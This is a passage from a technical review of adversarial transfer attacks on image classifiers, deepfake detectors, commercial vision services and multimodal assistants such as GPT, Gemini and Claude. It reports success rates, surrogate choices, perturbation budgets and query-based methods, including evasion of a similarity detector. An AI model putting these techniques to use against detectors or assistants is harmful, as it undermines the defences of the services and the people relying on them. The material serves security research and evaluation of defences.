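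The pair of networks also made a difference. VGG-11 was the easiest target for surrogates of the other two architectures. Alecci and colleagues call ResNet-18 the most effective surrogate, but they also describe its success rates as relatively low and later conclude that no architecture was best. They say their results challenge Demontis and colleagues, who found that simpler models make better surrogates and tougher targets. Yet ResNet-18 is the smallest of the three networks, with 11 million parameters, and VGG-11 the largest, with 132 million. If ResNet-18 was the best surrogate and VGG-11 the weakest target, the results support Demontis and colleagues, at least when complexity is measured by number of parameters.

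The task mattered as well. Attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguish bikes from motorbikes, which had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99, and well between models that distinguish men from women, which scored 0.82 to 0.95. Alecci and colleagues suggest that less accurate models are easier to fool. Some of the difference may come from counting images that the target would have misclassified without any attack, which would be more common with weaker targets. In the notes to their code, *Formalizing Attacker Scenarios for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Alecci and colleagues explain that they altered only images "the model" had classified correctly, which seems to mean the surrogate.

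### What class balance changes

To study class balance, the researchers examined TIFGSM attacks on the men-and-women models separately for each class. Attacks on pictures of men always worked against targets whose training data was 20% men, whatever the balance of the surrogate's training data. These attacks became harder as the target's training data approached an even split. Getting a target to classify a picture of a woman as a man was extremely hard when its training data was 20% men.

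A simple probability model shows why this could happen. A classifier that learns from a lopsided collection also learns that one answer is usually right. For an ideal classifier,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{man}\mid x)}{P(\text{woman}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{man})}{p(x\mid \text{woman})} + \log\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}$$

The left side is positive when the classifier answers "man". The first term on the right is the evidence in the picture $x$, and the last depends only on the proportions in the training data. This last term is zero for an even split and log(20/80), or about −1.39, when men make up 20% of the data.

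Suppose one picture gives evidence of 2 for "man", another gives evidence of 2 for "woman", and a transferred attack can shift the evidence by 1.5. With an even split of men and women, both pictures are still classified correctly after the attack, with a margin of 0.5. With 20% men, the man's picture starts with a margin of 0.61, so the attack succeeds, while the woman's picture starts with 3.39 and is still classified correctly. Real networks follow this formula only roughly, but the direction of the effect matches the measurements.

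Alecci and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in balance can severely weaken an attack. Their detailed results suggest that the balance of the target's own data matters more, since pictures of men made with every kind of surrogate fooled the 20% targets. A success rate averaged over both classes would hide this effect. If an attack fooled the target on every picture of a man and 10% of the pictures of women, the average on an even test set would be 55%.

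The difference between the classes matters for security because attackers often want to disguise the rare class. In many collections, for example, malware is rarer than ordinary software, and a malware author wants the detector to label it as ordinary. The researchers also found that images from the larger class generally needed stronger changes, so an attacker who wants to keep the changes small would do better to tune their strength separately for each class. A developer who reports only overall accuracy under attack could miss the rare class's weakness.

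### Bing images against Google images

The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction, using the models with a 20/80 split. For cats and dogs, the spread of success rates was almost the same in both directions. For men and women, attacks did better on the Google-trained models, which were also less accurate before the attacks.

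Both directions involve a mismatch, so comparing them doesn't show how much success an attacker loses by using the wrong source. Measuring that requires comparing matching and different sources with everything else equal, such as C2 against C6. It is also puzzling that the researchers report a significant difference (p = 0.01) for cats and dogs, the task where they describe the two curves as nearly overlapping.

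The two sources may also be more alike than two companies' private collections would be. The same people gathered and cleaned both sets in the same way, and Bing and Google can return the same photographs. The researchers describe removing duplicates within each set but don't mention removing them between sets. If the models also shared ImageNet weights, that would be another reason for their similarity. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the networks started from random weights, and new training images usually weakened the attack.

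### When a black square beats a gradient

An attacker unsure of the target might do better without a surrogate. Alecci and colleagues tried six image edits that don't need one: blurring, adding random noise, scattering black and white dots, removing colour, inverting colours and placing a black square somewhere in the central part of the image. They compared each edit with each of the seven computed attacks in all eight cases, making 336 comparisons per task.

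| Task | Comparisons the plain edit won | Share of 336 |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes and motorbikes | 79 | 24% |
| Cats and dogs | 81 | 24% |
| Men and women | 101 | 30% |

Most of the edits' wins came in the four cases with different architectures, where the computed attacks did badly. TIFGSM still generally beat the edits.

These numbers are counts of wins, however narrow. A blur that fools the target on 6% of images would beat an attack that fools it on 4%, though neither would be much use. The researchers found that the edits generally had little effect on their models, although they also call the edits solid black-box techniques. The most successful edit, the black square, also altered the pictures most. If it covers the face in a portrait, a person might not be able to classify the picture either, in which case the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

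The comparison is still useful as a control, because an attacker whose surrogate-based attack does no better than a blur has gained nothing from partial knowledge. Edits are also free and work the same way whatever the target. Alecci and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used simple image filters to get pornographic pictures past social networks' detectors. Those people only needed the pictures to stay recognisable to human viewers, so the changes could be visible.

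All these results come from two-class tasks and three convolutional networks that date from 2015 or earlier. The researchers call their tasks toy-like and warn that their conclusions may not extend to tasks with more classes.

### Adversarial training under the same mismatches

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested defences on these tasks. It compared ordinary training with nine variants in which altered images made up 20% of the training data. Some variants used images altered with FGSM or PGD, others used altered images from several architectures, and the simplest used images with ordinary noise. The comparison covered 240 targets per task and 129,600 tests.

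TIFGSM was again the strongest attack. BIM and RFGSM fooled the target less than 5% of the time in 24% of their tests, even though the tasks had only two classes and the changes to the images were visible.

To score a defence, the researchers compare the attack's success rate before and after the special training:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

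ASR is the attack success rate, and AMR is the attack mitigation rate. A defence that cuts ASR from 80% to 20% has an AMR of 75%. If ASR rises from 4% to 6%, AMR is −50%, although ASR rose by only two percentage points.

*Adaptive* training was generally the most effective variant. It makes new adversarial examples against the current model during training and gradually increases their strength. It scored up to 97% on bikes and motorbikes. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed for eight of the nine variants. The exception, which combined FGSM and PGD examples, lowered the F1 score by 4% on average.

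However, the special training made the model easier to fool in 20.5% of the assessments. Nearly three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had initially succeeded less than about 20% of the time, where small changes produce large negative scores. Failures against strong attacks were rare and slight.

Adversarial training also backfired more often when the architectures differed, in about 25% of tests compared with about 12% when they matched, after allowing for the number of pairs in each case. Marchiori and colleagues report the highest failure rates for C4 and C8, at 32% and 29%, but these percentages are shares of all failures, and the two cases together contain half of all the pairs. Attacks across architectures were weak anyway, so many of the failures there probably made little practical difference.

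Every surrogate in these tests had ordinary training, even when the target had adversarial training. Awad and colleagues found that attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates do far more damage to such targets, so the scores may overstate the targets' robustness to an attacker who guesses that the developer used this defence.

### Deepfake detectors

In January 2026, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, researchers at the technology company Thales, applied the scheme to a task with real attackers. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, they tested five detectors that judge whether a face is genuine or computer-altered. They kept the classes balanced, which left four cases. They limited changes to 9/255, much less than the earlier studies allowed. Besides PGD and FGSM, they used FPBA, an attack designed for such detectors that alters both pixels and frequency patterns.

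All the detectors were trained on one dataset, FaceForensics++. The researchers attacked images from that dataset and from Celeb-DF, whose fakes were made with a different method. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Images attacked | Surrogate and target | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same detector (C1) | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| FaceForensics++ | Different detectors (C3) | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
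| Celeb-DF | Same detector (C5) | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Celeb-DF | Different detectors (C7) | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

PGD succeeded 89.8% of the time across architectures, but such attacks had nearly always failed in the 2023 tests. Serrano and colleagues say they trained the detectors from scratch. If that is literally true, shared ImageNet weights can't explain the high success rate. The detectors did share their training images, and they all rely on faint traces of forgery that a small change can easily disturb. They may also have more similar internal designs than AlexNet, ResNet and VGG do, but the paper doesn't compare their designs in enough detail to tell.

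The Celeb-DF rows are a poor measure of missing knowledge. In the original scheme, C5 and C7 mean that the surrogate and target were trained on different data. Here both were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images changed. The attacker in the C5 row therefore had the target's exact weights, yet did slightly worse than an attacker who used a different detector as the surrogate. The researchers conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data, although every surrogate in the study was trained on it.

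The rates of around 50% on Celeb-DF are also hard to interpret because they include errors the detectors would have made without an attack. Without one, their average AUC was 0.80 on Celeb-DF, compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++.

Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors on data that was 20% adversarial examples. The next table gives the success rate averaged over the three attacks.

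| Adversarial examples used in training | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM, made on the same architecture | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| PGD, made on several architectures | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| All three attacks, made on several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training on a wider mix of attacks and surrogates gave much better protection on familiar images, but on Celeb-DF it barely helped or made matters worse. Training on FGSM examples alone raised the attacks' success rate on Celeb-DF by 10 to 13 points. A loss of accuracy on clean images doesn't explain this, since the clean-image AUC on Celeb-DF rose slightly after every kind of adversarial training for which the researchers report it. They suspect the detectors learnt to recognise the particular perturbations used in training, which look different on unfamiliar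 faces.

As in Marchiori and colleagues' tests, the attacker made all the adversarial examples on the original detectors, before the defence. The 5.2% in the C1 column is therefore the success rate of an attacker with outdated weights. An attacker with the retrained detector could compute its gradients directly and would probably do better.

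## Transfer attacks on commercial image-recognition services

Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's AWS Rekognition label the images customers upload and give each label a confidence score. The companies don't disclose the networks behind these services or the training data. Liu and colleagues' test on Clarifai suggested that transfer attacks could work under these conditions, but the researchers judged the labels by eye. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues ran a much larger test with fixed rules for success. Most of their attacks on services from Google, AWS, Baidu and Alibaba failed.

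The object task used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet categories, and the gender task used 200 faces, half of them men's. Each task used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, which produced 36,000 altered images. Most of the surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, trained with or without ImageNet pretraining. The nine attacks included FGSM and PGD but none of the methods designed for transfer.

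The perturbation budget was 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 25 levels out of 255. Mao and colleagues could sometimes see the noise at this budget, and they describe the experiment as a stress test.

### How to judge a service's answer

A service can give a sensible answer that doesn't match the ImageNet label. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). Scoring only the top label would count this as an error.

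Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a dictionary for each service. They looked at the labels it returned for the unaltered photographs and listed all those that fitted each category. In their slides, the entry for "engine" includes "Motor", "Van" and "Race Car", and the one for "baseball" includes "Team Sport" and "Athlete". They also ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and AWS. For Baidu and Alibaba, which give many of their labels low scores, they set the minimum at 10%.

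They then counted two things:

- An image is *misclassified* if no remaining label fits its original category.
- It is *matched* if a remaining label fits the wrong category that the surrogate chose.

Suppose the surrogate mistakes an altered baseball for an engine, and a service with a 50% confidence minimum returns "Race Car" at 80% and "Team Sport" at 60%. The image counts as matched because "Race Car" fits the engine category, but it doesn't count as misclassified because "Team Sport" fits the baseball category. If "Team Sport" drops to 45%, the image is both matched and misclassified. A service can therefore fail this test by becoming less confident in the right label, even if that label is still on its list.

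The dictionaries affect the results too. A broad entry makes misclassification rarer and matching more common, while a missing synonym does the opposite.

### Average success on four services

The table shows average rates, in per cent, over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The last two columns come from the gender task, which Google's service doesn't support.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
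|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

An attacker who picked a surrogate and an attack at random could expect these rates. No service was the most robust on every measure. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services on these figures, which depend on ten categories and hand-made dictionaries.

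Mao and colleagues use the matching rate to measure targeted attacks, but for most of the attacks the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave. On Alibaba, more images matched the target than were misclassified, so at least a third of the matched images also had a correct label. They conclude that targeted attacks transfer to real services, but the evidence would be stronger if they had also checked how often unaltered images match a wrong category by accident.

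### Reading the regression

To separate the effects of the service, the surrogate and the attack, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which estimates each rate as a sum of terms. For an FGSM attack on Google with a pretrained ResNet, the terms are

$$0.235 - 0.018 + 0.073 = 0.290$$

The 0.235 is the estimated misclassification rate for Google in a baseline case, which uses a surrogate without pretraining and UAP, an attack that combines many small perturbations into one. Pretraining the surrogate lowers the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, and switching from UAP to FGSM raises it by 7.3. The estimated rate with FGSM is therefore 29% if the surrogate is pretrained and 30.8% if it isn't, a difference of about four images in 200.

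The regression assumes that FGSM adds the same 7.3 points on every service, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it still fits well. The service alone explains 65% of the variation in the misclassification rate. Adding pretraining and the type of training data raises this to 66%, and adding the attack raises it to 90%. The surrogate's training therefore mattered much less than the choice of service and attack.

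### Clean errors, white-box rates and noise

Mao and colleagues don't subtract errors on clean images from the misclassification rates. They show accuracy on clean images only in a chart, and say it was similar for all four services.

The CW2 results help put an upper limit on the services' error rate for clean images. CW2 searches for a very small change that makes the surrogate misclassify an image, and it succeeded on the surrogates every time, which is the only white-box rate reported. On the services, the regression estimates an average misclassification rate of about 9% for CW2 and about 21% for FGSM. CW2's small changes are unlikely to correct many existing errors, so the average clean error rate is probably 9% or less. FGSM would then have caused errors on at least 12% of the images.

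Some of those errors may come from the size of the change alone. Mao and colleagues also tested random noise, which moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per image, stopping when one fooled the surrogate. The table compares the measured rates for this noise with regression estimates for FGSM at the same budget, for two kinds of pretrained surrogate.

| Service | FGSM from a ResNet (estimate) | FGSM from VGG-16 (estimate) | Random noise |
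|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 25% | 42% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 13% | 29% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 12% | 30% | 25.4% |

Following the surrogate's gradient appears to have worked worse than adding noise when the surrogate was a ResNet, but it worked better by about 5 to 12 points when the surrogate was VGG-16. An attacker who chose the ResNet therefore seems to have gained nothing from its gradient. The noise wasn't entirely independent of the surrogate, since the researchers used the surrogate to choose the noise pattern.

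Mao and colleagues conclude from a chart of all nine attacks that no architecture was the best surrogate. Their regression for VGG networks suggests that VGG-16 with FGSM may be an exception. This would fit Su and colleagues' finding that VGG examples transfer unusually well. VGG-16 was also 7.8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11, so the advantage doesn't consistently increase or decrease with depth.

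### Why pretraining barely helped

In the medical tests, attacks on some pretrained models became far stronger when the surrogate was pretrained too. On the commercial services, pretraining the surrogate lowered object misclassification by 1.8 points and raised matching by 2.0. In the gender task, pretraining raised the error rate by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men.

Any explanation is conjecture, because the companies don't publish their designs. The simplest explanation is that the services don't use the public ImageNet weights, in which case a pretrained surrogate would share no weights with the target. Amazon says it has access to billions of images a day, so it has little need for those weights.

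The comparison may also understate what an attacker gains from ImageNet. In the object task, the surrogates without pretraining were still trained on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories, so the test measured only the benefit of more ImageNet training.

Mao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives the surrogate different decision boundaries from the service's, which would hurt untargeted attacks. They think it also helps the surrogate represent what each category looks like, which would help targeted attacks. This explanation fits the results for objects, but they didn't test it, and they need a further assumption about simple tasks to explain why pretraining helped on the gender task.

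### Newer transfer attacks on services

The 2022 averages are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do now. *S$^4$ST* (2024) tested a targeted transfer attack on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. The attack succeeded 69.6% of the time on average with one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 91.7% with several surrogates. The test used five target labels on 100 images, and counted a success if the target label or a listed equivalent appeared anywhere in the service's answer. Unaltered images never met this condition on Baidu, so accidental matches can't explain the result there. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports a success rate of up to 70% on Google alone for an attack with several surrogates.

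Untargeted attacks have also improved. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 86% on Baidu and 80% on Alibaba with a vision transformer as the surrogate. These rates are based on only 50 images, all of which the services had labelled correctly before the attack.

These services can mislabel many images even without an attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) gives the accuracy of four Chinese services with and without an attack. The table shows its results for GRA, a transfer attack from 2023. The last column gives a lower bound on the share of correctly labelled images that the attack fooled.

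| Service | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | All wrong answers under attack | Correct images fooled (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 25.3% | 74.7% | 69% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 34.2% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 14.6% | 85.4% | 70% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 63% |

Under this study's rules, Tencent mislabelled more than half of the images before the attack, so counting every wrong answer makes it look much easier to fool than Alibaba. Among the images each service had labelled correctly, the attack may have fooled Tencent on a smaller share than Alibaba.

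The low clean accuracy probably comes partly from how the study matched labels. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that Baidu's service can recognise more than 100,000 categories, so its top label may be correct without being the expected one. The paper therefore gives two attack success rates. One counts an attack as successful if the top label is wrong, and the stricter one only if the right label is missing from the top five.

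### Attacks that also send queries

An attacker who can send the service many versions of an image doesn't have to rely on a single transferred attempt. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that generates many candidates on four public ImageNet networks, used as surrogates, and uses the service's answers to decide what to try next. The attack needs only the top label, without scores.

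The experiment used 20 images per service and allowed up to 1,000 queries for each image. An attack succeeded if it changed the service's main category for the image and kept the perturbation within the budget. One run limited the root-mean-square change across the image to about 8/255, and the other limited the change to each pixel to 16/255.

| Service | Success, overall limit | Average queries | Success, per-pixel limit | Average queries |
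|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171 | 70% | 335 |
| Microsoft Azure | 90% | 133 | 90% | 133 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 85% | 168 |
| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 90% | 108 |

The 90% success rate means 18 out of 20 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The service's mistakes on unmodified images don't inflate the rate, because an attack succeeds only if it changes the service's own answer.

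The averages include failed attacks, which used all 1,000 queries. Successful attacks under the overall limit took about 30 to 80 queries on average. At the prices Shen and colleagues quote, 200 queries cost at most 30 cents.

These results aren't directly comparable with Mao and colleagues' 2022 averages, which cover many weak attacks. Shen and colleagues tuned one strong attack to each image, and they didn't test Google or Alibaba. But both studies tested AWS, where the rate was 7.1% in the 2022 study and between 70% and 90% in Shen and colleagues' study, which made smaller changes to the images.

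The surrogates still saved the attacker many queries. In a laboratory test on an ImageNet network, the full attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with an average of 91 queries. Without the part that draws candidates from the surrogates, it succeeded 78.0% of the time with an average of 2,059 queries.

*DP-TRAE* (2025) also starts from a surrogate and then sends a limited number of queries. It changed Baidu's top three labels for 92% of 50 images, and many attacks succeeded before using all their queries.

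A service could look for customers who send many similar images, but this may not be enough. Shen and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on small CIFAR-10 images against Blacklight, which detects such similarity, because the attack's candidate images differ from one another. Adversarial training worked better, cutting the success rate under a per-pixel limit from 100% to 9.0%, but the rate rose to 56.3% when the attacker also had an adversarially trained surrogate.

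### Multimodal models in 2025

Many people now send images to general-purpose assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These *multimodal models* answer in sentences instead of returning a list of labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked several of them in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, without using queries to guide the attack. The attacker chooses a target image, then tries to alter a photograph so that the model describes it as if it showed the target image.

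The attack used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The researchers had the same commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

On 100 images, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on o1. It succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. The "over 90%" in the paper's title applies only to the OpenAI models.

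It also depends on a lenient threshold. In the instructions to the rating model, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that the descriptions share a general theme but aren't very similar. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images and counted successes at several thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
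| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A second measure, based on keywords the researchers wrote for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", supports the stricter reading. GPT-4o's description of the altered photograph included more than half of the keywords 54% of the time and all of them 13% of the time, so the attack often conveyed the main subject but rarely the whole scene. Even that is a large effect, since an older attack, AttackVLM, succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of the three models in the main comparison. That low rate suggests that attacks rarely pass the similarity test by accident.

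The attack succeeded less often with smaller perturbations. With a perturbation budget of 8, it succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. With a budget of 4, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

The best choice of surrogates depended on the target. Removing the largest CLIP model cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66% and on Gemini from 78% to 39%. Removing a smaller one, ViT-B/32, hardly affected those two but cut the rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. The commercial models may use image encoders that resemble different versions of CLIP, but the companies haven't disclosed enough to confirm this.

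These results are much better for the attacker than those of Silva and colleagues, who found that attacks on one CLIP model rarely worked on another. Li and colleagues allowed changes twice as large, and used three surrogates and an attack designed for transfer.

Models that reason at length before answering were no harder to fool. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking was fooled at a rate of 35%, about the same as without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the same image encoder has encoded the picture incorrectly.

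### Whether newer models resist

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, reran Li and colleagues' attack on newer models and compared it with later attacks, including their own, IAU-FOA. They used 1,000 pairs of images, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. The surrogates were three CLIP models, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small public multimodal model. The table shows success rates in per cent. They added the last five models in August 2026.

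| Model | Li and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack (2026) | IAU-FOA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 29.9 | 59.6 |
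| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 68.3 | 75.6 |

OpenAI's models have become harder to fool with a given attack. At the same threshold, the success rate of Li and colleagues' attack fell from 61.4% on GPT-4o to 28.5% on GPT-5.5, and MPCAttack did worse on all three versions of GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Success rates on Claude rose, from 5.5% for Claude 3.5 to 53.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The extra surrogates may explain part of that rise but can't easily explain the fall for GPT, since adding surrogates usually helps the attacker.

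Attacks have improved faster than the models' resistance. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the five newer ones, and even GPT-5.6 described more than half of the altered images as the attacker wanted. Other studies also find little sign that newer versions are safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that its attack beat earlier ones on average across ten commercial models and worked with different prompts.

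*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, with a strict success threshold of 0.9, four earlier attacks never succeeded on any of six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tested only those attacks at that threshold might conclude that the models were safe.

Sample size also affects the results. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the first six models with the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used to tune it, about 10 points higher than with the full 1,000.

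The attacks also work in the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows browser examples in which all three described an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza as a scene with elephants. These examples were selected, so they don't indicate how often such attacks succeed.

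Cleaning up the image before it reaches the model helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 pairs. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective method, DISCO, a network trained to restore the original image, still left it at 58.7%.

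## Predicting whether a particular adversarial image will transfer

An attacker can use an average success rate to estimate how many images in a large batch will work. That may be enough for a spammer who uploads thousands of pictures. But someone with one picture and one attempt needs to know whether that picture will work, and they can't learn this from the averages measured on commercial services.

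More attempts would seem to solve the problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

But real attempts are rarely independent. Some photographs are easier to attack than others, so an attacker who keeps altering the same one may fail every time for the same reason. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt with a given photograph works. The probability that at least one of five attempts with the same photograph works is $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^5]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs. The average success rate is 20% in all three rows of this made-up example.

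| How $p$ varies between photographs | One attempt | Five attempts with one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every photograph | 20% | 67% |
| 40% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 20% | 46% |
| 100% for a fifth of them, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |

Switching photographs helps only partly, because every attempt is against the same target. If the target's owner used adversarial training or an unusual architecture, all five attempts may fail. The owner may also respond to a failed attempt by blocking the account or checking later images more closely.

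### The case against predicting transfer

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat from transfer by ignoring the consequences of a failed attack. They describe someone who tests a disguise on a surrogate model before using it to get past an airport's face recognition. They think this person would stay at home even if the disguise had an 80% chance of working.

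A simple calculation shows when that makes sense. If success is worth $G$ and failure costs $C$, a single attempt pays off on average when

$$pG > (1-p)\,C$$

An attempt with an 80% chance of success is worthwhile only if the loss from getting caught is less than four times the gain from success. With a 20% chance, the loss must be less than a quarter of the gain.

Katzir and Elovici therefore define transfer for one image at a time. An image $x'$, made from $x$ on the surrogate $f_S$, transfers to the target $f_T$ if

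$$f_S(x') \neq f_S(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_T(x') \neq f_T(x)$$

So the target's decision boundary has to run between $x$ and $x'$. The boundary's position depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random weights that training started from. An attacker might know the data and the algorithm, but Katzir and Elovici assume the attacker can't know the random weights.

To measure how much those weights matter, they trained the attacker's surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture, data and training method, so that only the random starting weights differed. They made 100 adversarial examples from each image and counted how many of the targets each example fooled. They ran the experiment on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, and also tried the digit examples on 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees.

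The last two columns give the standard deviation of an example's success rate, first among examples made from one photograph and then among all examples.

| Targets | Average success, any wrong label | Spread within one photograph | Spread over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same architecture | 8% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture (VGG-19) | 36% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Digits, random forests | 74% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

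Which photograph was used mattered more than which perturbation, so the chance of success in five attempts with one photograph is much lower than the 67% above. Examples that fooled every target were extremely rare on CIFAR-10. Success on the neural networks correlated only weakly with success on the random forests (0.24).

In another test, Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of adversarial examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Matching examples had the same result on a target about 80% of the time, mostly because both failed to fool it. Excluding examples that fooled no target lowered agreement to 27%. They conclude that predicting transfer to a particular target is practically impossible without that target's weights. Arakelyan and colleagues cite this finding when they say that the practical importance of transfer is often overstated.

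The experiments don't fully support such a strong conclusion. The 27% comes from comparing two different altered images, one from each surrogate. An attacker would more likely make one image and test it on several networks of their own, but the researchers didn't test whether this predicts success. Their attack also moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, so its images only just fool the surrogate, and a slightly different boundary is enough to make them fail. An attacker who wanted a reliable result would go further past the boundary.

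The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that prediction can work. With an average of 36%, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48$, reached only if every example fools either all the targets or none. The reported 0.45 is close to that maximum. If that figure is right, most examples fooled nearly all the targets or hardly any, and an attacker could often have used a few home-made copies to tell which examples would transfer.

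The assumption about random weights also fits pretrained networks poorly, since only the new head starts from random values. Katzir and Elovici didn't test such networks.

### Ranking images before sending them

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, start from the same attacker, who can't test anything on the target. They accept that nobody can be sure about an unknown model, and ask instead which of many prepared images is most likely to work. The attacker makes the images on one surrogate and scores them on $m$ others:

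$$S(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - P_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

Here $P_j(y \mid x')$ is the probability that network $j$ still gives to the correct label $y$. If three networks give it 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the image scores 0.8. If the probabilities for another image are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, it scores 0.5, so the attacker sends the first image. Counting how many of the three networks each image fools would leave too many ties. Unlike ensemble attacks, which use several surrogates to make an image, this method uses them to choose one.

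Levy and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 and used three networks for scoring. They left out images that the target misclassified before the attack. The table shows how often examples made on an ImageNet ResNet-18 fooled five other ImageNet networks.

| Target | All examples | Top-ranked 20% | Top-ranked 10% | Top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 39% | 95% | 99% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 36% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
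| EfficientNet-B2 | 27% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| ViT-B/16 | 21% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 20% | 75% | 88% | 95% |

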